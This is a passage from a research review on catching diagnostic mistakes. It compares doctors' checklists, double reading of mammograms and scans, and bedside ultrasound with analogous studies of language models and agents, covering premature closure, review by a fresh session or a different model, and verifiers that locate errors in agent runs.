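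Physicians with the cards had an average error rate of 11.2%, compared with 17.8% for those without, but the difference was not significant. The cards can explain only about two percentage points of it, because only one of the 53 patients in the checklist group had a wrong diagnosis corrected after the physician read the card. The physician had blamed kidney failure for the patient's swollen legs, but the card led the physician to suspect two medicines instead. The swelling went away after the patient stopped taking them. No physician gave up a correct diagnosis after reading a card.

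The rest of the difference may be due to chance. Physicians who used the card may also have thought harder because they knew they would have to read out a list. They named 4.3 possible diagnoses on average before reading the card and 6.5 afterwards, compared with 3.4 for physicians who worked as usual. Yet the card prompted an extra test for only one patient, and a physician can list more diagnoses without checking whether the patient has them.

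In the emergency department alone, the error rates were 19.1% with the cards and 45.0% without, but this unplanned comparison involved only five physicians. The researchers estimated that they would have needed about 230 patients in each group to detect a fall from 20% to 10%. They had meant to study patients who were hard to diagnose, but the most common final diagnoses were back pain, urinary infections and colds.

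### Electrocardiograms and the pooled evidence

Checklists for reading an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, instead list features to examine, such as the heart rate. They direct attention to evidence already in the tracing. In *Checklists improve experts' diagnostic decisions* (2013), experts corrected 0.29 errors per ECG when they checked their readings with such a list and 0.03 when they checked without one. In *Finding and fixing mistakes*, 44 clinicians each read ten ECGs and then used a checklist. Clinicians at every level found and fixed mistakes, and novices benefited most.

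Later results were less encouraging. A 2019 experiment gave residents and cardiology fellows 20 ECGs, half of them designed to mislead, along with a checklist of features, a checklist about cognitive biases, or neither. Neither checklist significantly improved performance. In a Dutch experiment, 42 general practice residents read nine ECGs, then read the same ones a week later with a checklist. Their average accuracy rose from 0.55 to 0.63, which was not significant. Their confidence matched their accuracy more closely the second time, unlike that of the students in Berlin, but practice alone could explain both changes.

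Case difficulty may also matter. AHRQ's *Content-Specific Checklists* summarises an experiment by Shimizu and colleagues in which a differential checklist made medical students more accurate, particularly in difficult cases, while a general checklist had no significant effect. In easy cases, however, checklists made the students less accurate.

Staal, Hooftman and Gunput (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace*, combined experiments on many kinds of reasoning tool. They found 29 studies with 2,732 participants, then left out three that had trained people to use the tool before measuring its effect. In the remaining 26, the tools improved accuracy by 0.20 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29). If scores had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, this would be a gain of four points.

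The meta-analysis found no significant differences between subgroups, so it doesn't confirm that naming diseases works better than asking general questions. AHRQ considers checklists with specific content more promising but calls the evidence thin. An average can also hide how much a list's effect depends on whether it contains the answer. In the Berlin experiment, students with a list were right in 59% of cases, ten percentage points more than students with no instructions. They did 26 points better when the list contained the answer and six points worse when it didn't.

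### Using a list to question or to confirm

A list may not help correct a diagnosis if doctors only check that their own idea is on it. Three earlier studies found that family physicians were more accurate when they received suggestions at the start of a consultation. Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues looked for the reason in three online experiments with family physicians in England (*Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, 2022). The physicians read a short description of a patient, named a likely diagnosis and rated their certainty. Some then saw a list of other possibilities before receiving more information.

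In the first experiment, 194 physicians each diagnosed one patient with a list and one without. The further information was ambiguous. The physicians changed their diagnosis in 50% of cases with the list and 47% without it, which was not a significant difference.

In the second experiment, 248 physicians could request up to seven further findings, all designed to be neutral. Physicians who had seen a list rated these findings as slightly more supportive of their first diagnosis than the others did (5.8 against 5.5 out of 10). The list usually included that diagnosis, so Kourtidis and colleagues suspected that the list had reassured the physicians.

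To test this, they removed the most likely diagnosis from the list and recruited new physicians. Among physicians whose first idea was the expected diagnosis, the share who later changed it was:

- 18.0% with no list
- 9.4% with a list that included their first idea
- 18.9% with a list that left it out.

The difference between the two kinds of list was significant, which fits the idea that physicians used the list to confirm their diagnosis. But the comparison is imperfect because the physicians in the 9.4% group had already diagnosed another patient without a list, while those in the 18.9% group were a separate sample who saw only one patient. The description pointed to the first diagnosis and the later findings were neutral, so keeping that diagnosis was usually sensible. The experiments therefore can't show whether the lists led to more wrong diagnoses.

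Finding a common disease on a list should hardly reassure anyone, because it would appear on almost any list for that complaint. A physician who treats its presence as agreement is relying on evidence that has little to do with the patient, a mistake similar to double counting copied labels.

The physicians' initial certainty had a much clearer effect than the lists. In all three experiments, those who were surer of their first diagnosis were less likely to change it, and in the last two they requested fewer findings. Average certainty was only about 6 out of 10, so the experiments can't show how a list affects a doctor who is almost sure. Kourtidis and colleagues point out that asking physicians to state their certainty may have made them less willing to change their minds. The earlier, more successful studies did not ask for it. A list might therefore work better if doctors see it before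 they commit to a diagnosis, and perhaps before they read a colleague's.

### When the right option is missing

Language models often choose from a list even when every option is wrong. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested this in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* with 990 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which is based on American licensing exams, and AfriMed-QA, which comes from African medical schools. They deleted the right option from half of the questions. The models could choose an option or abstain. A stricter prompt, called the safety prompt, required them to abstain unless highly confident that one option was clearly correct.

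The table shows how often each model chose an option when none was right.

| Model | MedQA, ordinary prompt | MedQA, safety prompt | AfriMed-QA, ordinary prompt | AfriMed-QA, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 68% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 82% | 66% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 53% | 45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% | 74% | 48% |

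The safety prompt reduced the average rate of choosing a wrong option on the altered questions from about 70% to 48%. Grok 3 improved most but became less accurate on questions that still had a right option. The other four models lost only one percentage point of accuracy on those questions but still chose a wrong option for about 52% of the altered ones.

The test was somewhat unfair to the models. The instructions asked for the best answer, and exam questions normally include a correct option, so a model might reasonably have picked the closest one. The models also had no separate field for their own diagnosis. The Berlin students could write down any disease, and were still right in 43% of cases when their list lacked the answer. The experiment shows that models often fail to reject an incomplete list, but it doesn't show whether they could have named the missing diagnosis.

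Handler and colleagues also tested open-ended questions. On 861 health conversations, the models gave inappropriately direct answers 30% of the time, and the safety prompt reduced each model's rate by 4 to 8 percentage points. On 191 messages that physicians had written to provoke unsafe answers, the average rate was 78%, and the safety prompt reduced the rate by 9 to 20 points. GPT-5.4, one of the tested models, judged the answers, but a second model largely agreed with its judgments.

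The models did worst on questions that lacked important context but contained no obvious sign of danger. They answered 73% to 96% of these without seeking clarification. When a patient described recurrent hand tremors, for example, Grok 3 listed possible causes in detail and gave interim advice before recommending follow-up. Handler and colleagues treat this as premature closure, although the model had not settled on a single cause. By their standard, listing alternatives doesn't prevent premature closure if the model never asks for the information it needs to choose between them.

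### Agents that track several hypotheses

Some agents must name several explanations before they settle on one. *DeepRewind* (2026), a paper on agents that research questions, includes a prompt that requires at least two competing answers. The prompt is close to a general checklist, because the model has to think of the alternatives itself.

Other designs generate candidate explanations more systematically. *FVDebug* (2025) describes an agent that investigates failures in formal verification, the mathematical checking of a design. Another component first marks every suspicious point, and the agent turns these points into at least three competing explanations. It keeps even the weak ones for the final report. In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), which deals with software faults in heavy vehicles, separate analysts use different techniques. One sorts possible causes into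 categories to avoid overlooking any, and compares where the problem occurred with where it could have occurred but didn't. The analysts must also record evidence against each hypothesis.

*LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) describes an agent that diagnoses technical faults, such as a water pump that sometimes fails to start, and updates its list of possible causes as the user answers questions. The list includes an "other cause" entry for causes not otherwise listed, but the agent can't choose that entry as its final diagnosis. All of these designs combine several features, so a high success rate would not by itself show that keeping alternatives open had helped.

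Some experiments suggest that instructions alone have little effect. Keeping a ledger of open possibilities did not help the agents in Liu's experiment. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) tested the opposite instruction, telling an agent at step 3 to commit to a reasoning strategy. Across 100 questions with ten runs each, the agent's accuracy did not differ significantly from that of an agent given neutral text of the same length. But the standard agent already answered 89 of the questions correctly and consistently, which left little room to improve, and committing to a strategy is different from committing to an answer.

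A model can also list several possibilities and still build its work on the wrong one. In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave ambiguous requests to two models from 2025, along with the information needed to understand the requests. In their opening example, a user wants help with a memo for a "review", and the assistant assumes this means a board meeting. The user then explains that the review is an analysis of an engineering failure, but the revised memo still sounds as if it were written for a board.

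Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 50.0% of tasks when the clarification came before the ambiguous request and 42.8% when it came after. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 55.4% and 45.7%. Traces of the wrong interpretation were about twice as common in coding as in writing, perhaps because an early assumption affects a program's structure. Asking the models to think step by step could reduce wrong commitments in their reasoning, but it didn't reliably improve the final result. Lin and colleagues argue that a model also has to discard contradicted hypotheses and rebuild its work without them. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers, including its own. The effect of order may also partly reflect how much weight models give to recent text.

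Counting hypotheses is therefore a poor measure of open-mindedness. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of how models diagnose failures in cloud software, counts a model as anchoring if it names fewer than two reasonable alternatives. It also counts a model as anchoring if it plans to explore alternatives but doesn't follow through, such as when it plans to examine three services and checks only one.

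*Failing to Falsify* (2026) measures how a model chooses its tests, using a ratio from a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. People in that experiment tried to discover a hidden rule by proposing sets of three numbers. The ratio is the number of proposals that contradict a person's current hypothesis divided by the number that fit it. People with higher ratios tended to find the rule earlier and more often. The measure is imperfect because a proposal that fits the hypothesis can also disprove it if the real rule is narrower.

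### Supplying a candidate or asking for more thought

The evidence for giving people a list of possible diagnoses is better than the evidence for asking them to think of alternatives, but it comes mainly from students and shows a benefit only when the list includes the correct diagnosis. Whether alternatives are supplied or requested probably matters for agents too. An agent that has narrowed its search to one folder, as often happened in *DistDebug-Bench*, might respond to a request for three hypotheses with three faults in that folder. A list of every subsystem would at least include the one with the fault.

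A modern language model, like an experienced doctor, may already be able to name almost every plausible cause, so a list would help mainly by bringing up causes it had overlooked. An "other cause" entry could signal that the list may be incomplete. That may not be enough, though, because Kämmer and colleagues warned their students that the list might be incomplete, and an incomplete list still made the students more confident.

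## Does a second reader catch what the first one missed?

A second reader usually catches some of the first one's mistakes, but fewer than you would expect from their individual accuracy, because both tend to miss the same hard cases. Second readings also produce false alarms, and a reader who can see the first verdict sometimes copies it. When language models check each other's work, a reviewer from a different developer finds partly different errors, though it isn't clear whether this is because the model is different or because it is better.

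### How often two readers miss the same case

Suppose that each of two readers misses 20% of cases. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same case 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If their mistakes are correlated, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is each reader's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. The correlation is 0 if one reader's misses say nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always miss the same cases. At a correlation of 0.5, both readers miss 12% of cases. The second reader then catches 40% of the first reader's misses instead of 80%.

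Readers' mistakes can be correlated even if they never communicate, because a faint shadow is hard for everyone to see. If the second reader also knows what the first one decided, copying can raise the correlation further.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate a rough correlation from published miss rates. The first three rows of the table use studies collected in *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018). *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis*, which reports on 230 women with cancer in a screening trial in Oslo, is the source for the last row.

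| What the readers looked for | Missed by one reader | Missed by both | Missed by both if independent | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer on breast MRI scans | 20% | 9% | 4% | 0.31 |
| Lung cancer on chest radiographs | 67% | 54% | 45% | 0.41 |
| Small nodules on lung CT scans | 46% | 33% | 21% | 0.48 |
| Cancer on mammograms, Oslo | 35% | 24% | 12% | 0.51 |

These correlations are approximate. The single-reader miss rates are averages, and the 457 lung nodules came from only nine patients. In Oslo, researchers knew about the cancers that both mammogram readers missed only because two other radiologists examined the same women by tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into slices. Nobody could count the cancers that all four radiologists missed, so the true correlation for mammograms is probably higher.

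The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If each reader wrongly flags 5% of healthy people and either can trigger further tests, two readers whose errors are independent will together flag 9.75% of them. Two readers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 will flag 7.4%. So readers who make similar mistakes raise fewer false alarms together, but they also catch fewer cases.

### A second look at 99,013 mammograms

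The largest body of evidence comes from breast screening, because many European programmes have two people read every mammogram. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 screening examinations in the southern Netherlands. Neither radiologist saw the other's opinion, and the programme recalled a woman for further tests if either radiologist wanted her recalled.

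The first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer. The second readers raised about six and a half false alarms for each extra cancer they found, compared with fewer than four per cancer for the first readers.

It is harder to tell what share of the first readers' misses this represents. Doctors later diagnosed 162 interval cancers, which are cancers found between one screening and the next. Another six had been found when a supervisor followed up concerns raised by the staff who took the images. If all of these count as misses, the second readers caught 82 of 250 misses, or about a third. But many interval cancers are invisible or not yet present at screening. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* cites reviews in which radiologists who knew the outcome could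 see 20% to 25% of them on the earlier mammograms. If a quarter were visible here, the second readers caught nearly two-thirds of the cancers that the first readers missed but could have found.

Coolen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the patient. Among the invasive ones, 59% were of the least aggressive grade, compared with 40% of the invasive cancers the first readers found. The researchers also can't be sure that the first readers would have read the same way without a colleague to back them up.

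A programme can reduce false alarms by having a third reader or a meeting settle disagreements. In Oslo, at least one of four readings raised a concern about 3,794 women, and a consensus meeting dismissed the concern for 75% of them. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* reports that double reading leads to more recalls than single reading if nobody settles the disagreements, and fewer if somebody does. It also cites two studies in which women whose cases a meeting had dismissed later had more interval cancers than women whom both readers had cleared. A meeting can also overrule the one reader who was right, as the attending physician overruled the two residents who questioned the diagnosis of heart failure.

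### Software as the other reader

Some programmes have begun to use AI for part of this work. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* summarises two Swedish studies. In a randomised trial of 80,033 women by Lång and colleagues, screening with AI support found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 for ordinary double reading. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, and AI support reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. In the other study, by Dembrower and colleagues, one radiologist and an AI system together detected 261 cancers, while two radiologists detected 250.

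These totals show that AI can take over much of a second reader's work, but not whether it makes different mistakes from a radiologist, which is what matters for catching the first reader's misses.

Two older studies in Geijer and Geijer's review come closer. In the lung-nodule study from the table, one radiologist found 54% of the nodules, two together found 67%, and one radiologist with detection software found 79%. In the other study, with 20 patients, the figures were 50%, 63% and 76% to 85%. The software may have added more than a second radiologist because it works differently from one. Or it may have added more because it flagged more spots, since in the first study it produced more false positives than the radiologists did.

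### When the second reader can see the first verdict

In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) used records of 1,119,191 women from 43 English screening centres to examine whether second readers follow the first. The reporting software could hide the first reader's decision from the second, and did so for 34% of the women.

When the first reader had decided to recall a woman attending her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they could not. When the first reader had seen no reason to recall her, the second reader recalled her 2.3% of the time either way.

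Second readers therefore seem to have copied some of the first readers' decisions to recall women, but none of their decisions to clear them. This makes sense, because first readers clear about 95% of women, so one more clearance gives a colleague very little information. A recall is rarer and more specific, which makes it more like a named diagnosis in a patient's notes.

In England, the centres send a case to a third reader or a group when the first two readers disagree. If the second reader copies the first reader's alarm, the case often skips that check. After all checks, the centres recalled 4.16% of women when the second reader could see the first decision and 3.96% when it was hidden. They detected cancer in almost the same share of women either way (0.86% and 0.88%). Hiding the first decision seems to have spared some women needless tests without clearly finding more cancers.

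The centres weren't randomly assigned to show or hide the first reader's verdict, and those that hid it may have had better readers. Their first readers also recalled fewer women (5.09% against 5.35%), even though a first reader has no earlier verdict to copy. However, Cooper and colleagues found a similar difference in final recall rates within six centres that used both methods.

A Dutch study gives stronger evidence for hiding the first reader's verdict from the second. Screening picked up 83.1% of the cancers that were eventually diagnosed when the verdict was hidden, compared with 75.5% when it was visible. Hiding it also led to more recalls (3.3% against 2.9%). The Dutch programme recalled every woman whom either reader flagged, so a second reader's independent opinion could not be overruled. But the number of cancers detected per 1,000 women did not differ significantly, and the higher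 percentage was partly due to fewer interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds.

Even when the first reader's decision is hidden, the second reader may still see it. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that second readers in Britain can choose to reveal it.

### Second opinions on patients who are already ill

Geijer and Geijer reviewed 46 studies in which radiologists reread patients' scans, excluding screening. Rates of disagreement ranged from 0.4% to 22%. At the low end, specialists found 4 clinically significant errors in 1,081 emergency head scans. At the high end, pediatric radiologists had major disagreements with 22% of the reports on 773 cases referred to their hospital. When a final diagnosis was available for those children, the second reading was more accurate in 90% of cases.

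The children's radiologists were more specialised than the first readers, and difficult cases are more likely to reach a specialist hospital, so a hospital that reread all its own scans would probably find fewer mistakes. Many disagreements also make little difference. In one study of abdominal injuries, second readers disagreed with 30% of the original readings, but care changed for only 2.3% of the patients. In another study, of 177 injured patients, second readers found overlooked injuries in 85 patients but also missed injuries in 14.

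Pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue, disagree with each other roughly as often as radiologists do. *Improved cytodiagnostics and quality of patient care through double reading* reports major disagreements in 2% to 28% of second opinions, depending mainly on the organ.

*Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (Van Such, Lohr and colleagues, 2017) compared the diagnoses of 286 patients before and after primary-care clinicians referred them to the Mayo Clinic. The final diagnosis was distinctly different for 21% of the patients, more precise for 66% and the same for 12%.

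Clinicians mostly refer the patients who puzzle them, so the 21% isn't the error rate of primary care. The Mayo doctors could also examine the patients and order tests, so the figure doesn't show what a second look at the same evidence would achieve. The comparison treats Mayo's diagnosis as correct. If its doctors had adopted a wrong diagnosis from the referral letter, the case would have counted as agreement.

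### Separate opinions or a joint one?

More readers can help if each reaches an opinion alone. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians vs Individual Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) used cases that doctors and medical students had solved separately on an online platform. Individuals had the right diagnosis among their top three in 62.5% of cases. When the researchers combined the lists of nine people, the top three included it in 85.6%. These were written cases, and a hospital can rarely ask nine doctors about one patient.

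A second reader seems to help less when the two read together than when they read separately. In the chest-radiograph study from the table, a single reader found 33% of lung cancers. Pairs who read separately found 46%, counting any cancer that either of them saw, and pairs who had to agree on one answer found 37%. The joint readers raised fewer false alarms, correctly clearing 92% of the radiographs without cancer, compared with 87% for pairs who read separately.

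In a 1978 experiment with 100 chest radiographs, also in Geijer and Geijer's review, a third radiologist broke ties between two others without being told what they disagreed about. This was the most effective method tested. It reduced errors by 37% and increased the cost of each error-free reading by 19%.

### The doctor who takes over

A handoff gives the case a second reader, even if nobody planned one. The incoming doctor can review the record and examine the patient again, but usually starts from the previous doctor's diagnosis.

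*Leveraging care transitions to identify diagnostic errors in hospital medicine*, the Northwestern study discussed earlier, looked for mistakes by sending hospitalists who were taking over a service a questionnaire about up to two patients each. It asked whether the diagnosis had changed and, if so, whether the illness had developed, the diagnosis had become more precise or the original had been replaced. Two physicians then separately reviewed every changed diagnosis, and a third settled their disagreements.

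The reviewers traced the 59 diagnostic errors they found among the 184 changed diagnoses to four main causes:

- missing something in the electronic record
- not considering the right diagnosis
- not ordering a test or a consultation
- missing a finding on physical examination.

Of the 59 errors, 48 caused no harm, 10 caused some and one probably contributed to a death.

The reviewers didn't examine the other 827 patients, whose diagnoses stayed the same. That group would include any patient whose wrong diagnosis had gathered momentum. The questionnaire may also have prompted doctors to check more carefully than they would at an ordinary handover.

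Researchers could look for such mistakes by giving another doctor the test results of a random sample of those 827 patients without revealing the diagnoses. The breast-screening studies suggest that incoming doctors might also benefit from seeing the findings before the diagnosis, but none of those studies tested this at a handoff.

### Reviewing a text in a fresh session

For a language model, the equivalent of the incoming doctor is a new session. In *Cross-Context Review*, the experiment with 150 planted errors discussed earlier, Song tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 of its own texts better in a session that contained the finished text but not the conversation that had produced it. The errors included a function that counted Saturdays as working days and a talk that credited the wrong company with inventing a protocol.

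The fresh session had the highest average F1 score, and the first version of the paper, from March 2026, claimed that it beat every alternative. That claim relied on the first of three runs, in which the fresh session scored 37.2, compared with 25.0 and 23.7 in the other two.

The revised version averages the runs and excludes the single reviews with doubtful records. The fresh session still clearly beat a second review in the old session, but its lead over a single review in the old session was no longer significant, though it would have been with the doubtful reviews included.

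The fresh sessions found 27.1% of the planted errors, compared with 28.3% for a single review in the original session. They still scored slightly higher because they made fewer reports that matched no planted error, 3.1 per text against 4.2. The fresh sessions also answered in English and the original ones in Korean, and the program that matched reports to errors relied partly on Korean keywords.

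Song suspects that a model is less critical of text that appears as its own earlier output. Tsui tested this more directly on fourteen models, in an experiment Song cites. The models often failed to correct mistakes in their own output but corrected the same mistakes in a user's message or another outside source. None was a reasoning model, so the effect may be weaker in current systems.

### Reviewing a text with a different model

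In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (October 2026), Song gave the same 30 texts to GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 alone had an F1 score of 32, not significantly better than Claude in a fresh session. It made more difference when its review was combined with another. In the table, an error counts as found if either review found it.

| Texts | Two reviews | Planted errors found |
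|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Claude and Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| All 30 | Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| 29 texts with no failed review | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| 29 texts with no failed review | Claude and GPT-5.4 | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

Replacing the second Claude review with one by GPT-5.4 raised the share of errors found by 14 percentage points (confidence interval 7 to 22). But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not significant. GPT-5.4 may have helped mainly because it was the better reviewer, in which case a stronger version of Claude might have helped just as much.

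The two models tended to miss the same errors. In the mixed pair, Claude missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86, including 65 that both missed. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54. The correlation between their misses is about 0.31, using the formula for two readers generalised to unequal miss rates. This is the same as for the radiologists reading breast MRI scans.

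The advantage of a different model shrank or disappeared in several other comparisons:

- **Weaker reviewers.** Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored no higher than Claude in a fresh session.
- **Code.** Claude had the best score on code (40.7, against 37.2 for GPT-5.4), whereas GPT-5.4 was far ahead on technical documents (42.1 against 24.5). Song did not test these differences for significance.
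- **A third model.** Adding a review by Gemini 2.5 Pro to the mixed pair raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.
- **Other data.** When Song repeated the comparison with published results from an older benchmark, the mixed pair found about as many errors as two reviews by one model.

The 14-point gain may also be overstated. Claude's three fresh-session runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the comparison in the table used one of the best combinations of runs. Across all combinations, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors and pairs of Claude reviews found 30% to 43%. These ranges don't overlap, which suggests the difference is real, although the combinations reuse the same reviews.

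Using a different model as the reviewer introduces new false alarms. About 9% of the false alarms from GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models seemed to come from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. Most often, the reviewer flagged a real feature or tool connected with Claude as nonexistent. An agent that acted on such a report would introduce an error into correct work.

### Finding the first mistake in an agent's run

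Checking an agent's run is harder than checking a short text, because the reader has to follow dozens of steps and decide which was the first to go wrong. Rahman and colleagues gave this task to six leading models, using runs people had annotated for TRAVERSE. The table shows how four of the models did on software repairs. The last column is calculated from the precision and recall figures in the paper.

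| Judge | Exact first mistake | Within three steps | Failed runs flagged | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27% | 46% | 71% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 49% | 82% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12% | 31% | 62% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7% | 17% | 32% | 17% |

On computer-use tasks, the best judge found the exact step where the error occurred in 32% of failed runs. On much shorter biology runs, the best judge found it in 63%. Some of the near misses may be reasonable disagreements, since human annotators didn't always choose the same step.

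Rahman and colleagues conclude that judging whether a run failed is much easier than finding where it failed, but their figures cast doubt on this for the two main kinds of task. On software runs, the best judge had an F1 score of 69.9. Half of those runs had failed, so a judge that flagged every run as a failure would have scored 67.5. On computer-use runs, the best judge scored 88.2, and flagging every run would have scored 85.7. GPT-5.5 nearly did this, flagging 98% of the failed computer-use runs and about 80% of the correct ones.

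When a second reader objects to most correct work, its objections give an agent little reason to reconsider any particular step. Claude Opus 4.6 had the opposite problem on software runs and missed two-thirds of the failures.

### Scout, a small model trained to judge

Rahman and colleagues then trained their own verifier, Scout, from a model with 4 billion parameters, very small by current standards. They started with 1,904 runs in which every step was labelled correct or incorrect. They gave Gemini 3 Flash the labels to write an explanation for each one, and Scout learned to produce such explanations. In a second stage, Scout judged runs by itself and received a reward when its verdicts matched the labels.

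The design of that reward addresses the bias of the larger judges. Most steps in a run are correct, so a verifier can look accurate by approving everything. Rahman and colleagues multiplied the share of correct steps approved by the share of incorrect steps caught. Approving everything in a failed run therefore earns 1 × 0 = 0 for its steps, and condemning everything also earns 0. If they had averaged the two shares, approving everything would have earned (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. A smaller part of the reward depended on whether Scout judged the whole run correctly.

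On 258 runs kept out of its training, Scout located the first mistake more accurately than the much larger models. Rahman and colleagues report that it could also do this in biology tasks, although it had not trained on that field. This suggests that models can learn to judge runs from good examples, and that a model can be strong at general tasks without having this skill.

Scout also improved the results of working agents by choosing among several attempts at the same task.

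| Benchmark | One attempt | Scout's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (computer use) | 81.8% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 75.6% | 78.0% |
| BixBench (biology) | 50.1% | 53.2% |

The gain is largest on Terminal-Bench, but that benchmark has only 89 tasks, so the gain amounts to seven or eight more tasks solved. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84.3% when it chose among the same attempts, about five tasks fewer than Scout. Most of Scout's training runs came from terminal tasks, which probably helped it there.

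Choosing the best attempt is different from correcting a mistake. Scout gave the agent no feedback on where it had gone wrong, and the winning run may never have contained the error. The method avoids momentum because each attempt starts afresh, so a wrong guess doesn't carry over. It uses several times as much computing, about five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench, and it can't help if the agent makes the same wrong guess every time.

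### What makes a second reading independent

Four methods could keep a second reader from making the same mistakes as the first, and researchers have tested some much better than others.

Cooper and colleagues' data and the Dutch study provide evidence on how not knowing the first verdict affects a second radiologist. There is little such evidence for language models. Song mentions an earlier pilot in which one session did the work, another verified it and a third directed them. The later sessions could see the earlier conclusions and merely confirmed them.

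In Song's experiments, using a new session alone changed little. When Claude reviewed once in the original session and once in a fresh one, both reviews caught, on average, 60% of the errors that either found. The overlap between two fresh-session reviews was 52%, so reviews from different kinds of session differed no more than two reviews from fresh sessions.

**A different model.** Claude and GPT-5.4 shared 46%, which suggests that changing the model makes more difference than changing the session. But models from different developers still make many of the same errors. Song cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which pairs of models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one leaderboard. The more accurate models had more similar errors, so an independent second reader may become harder to find as models improve.

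The radiologists all had the images, and Song's reviewers all had the full text. None of these experiments tested a second reader who had only a summary, which is often all an agent has after a handoff. Such a reader can't find a contradiction that the summary leaves out.

In the record of an agent's run, the original evidence is hard to separate from the first verdict. A second reader needs the commands and their results, but the record also includes the agent's explanations of why each step made sense. An experimenter could delete those explanations from half of the runs and see whether judges then found the first mistake more often. Some runs in TRAVERSE lack them because OpenHands, one of the programs that ran the agents, doesn't record its reasoning. But those runs also differ from the others in how the agent worked, so comparing the two groups wouldn't isolate the effect of the explanations.

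## Does new evidence do more than renewed thinking?

New evidence can settle questions that more thinking can't, but researchers have rarely compared the two directly. In the largest randomised trial discussed here, bedside ultrasound led to better treatment but not to more accurate diagnoses. AI agents recover from mistakes far more often on tasks with automatic tests, though the tests may not be the reason. Agents also ignore much of the evidence they already have, so giving them more may not help.

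Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that a patient's findings justify 60% confidence in disease A and 40% in disease B, and a doctor has reached 84% for A by counting the same findings several times. Careful thought could bring her back to 60%, but to find out which disease the patient has, she needs a new observation that is more likely with one disease than with the other.

### Ultrasound at the bedside

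A doctor can scan a breathless patient's heart and lungs with ultrasound in minutes and see what an ordinary examination may miss, such as fluid around the lungs. Zieleskiewicz, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Bedside POCUS during ward emergencies is associated with improved diagnosis and outcome*, followed 165 patients at a Marseille hospital whose breathing or circulation had suddenly begun to fail. Two teams responded to these emergencies on alternate days, and only one used a handheld ultrasound scanner. Two physicians who didn't know which team had seen each patient later determined the definitive diagnosis from the records.

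The team with the scanner made an adequate diagnosis at the bedside in 94% of cases, compared with 80% for the other team. Almost all the gain was in patients with respiratory failure (93% against 75%). The team with the scanner also gave patients their first treatment after a median of 15 minutes instead of 34.

Alternating the days shared out the patients fairly evenly, but it can't separate the effect of the scanner from that of the team using it. The scanning team also followed a treatment protocol that the other team didn't have, which may explain some of its speed. The other team's patients were probably sicker, since 27% of them had mottled skin, a sign of poor circulation, compared with 10% of the scanning team's. When Zieleskiewicz and colleagues compared patients of similar severity, the gap in diagnosis remained (93% for the scanning team against 78%). The gap in deaths shrank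 from 17% against 35% to 29% against 34% and was no longer statistically significant.

*Impact of a Point-of-Care Ultrasound Training Program on the Management of Patients* (Bieler, von Düring and colleagues, 2025) found a much bigger improvement after junior emergency doctors in Switzerland learned to scan patients with failing breathing or circulation. The training consisted of 20 hours online, a day of practice and ten supervised scans. The final hospital diagnosis confirmed the emergency diagnosis in 36 of 69 patients (52.2%) before the training and in 51 of 54 (94.4%) afterwards.

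In a before-and-after study, anything else that changed in the meantime could have caused the improvement, and here several things did change:

- **The patients.** Senior doctors decided whom to include, partly according to how busy the department was. They included about one patient every four days before the training and one every nine days after it. The later patients' median BNP, the blood marker for heart failure, was twice as high, which may have made their condition easier to recognise.
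- **Other tests.** A somewhat larger share of patients had a CT scan in the second period.
- **Supervision.** A senior doctor reviewed every junior doctor's images, so the juniors gained a second reader along with a new test.

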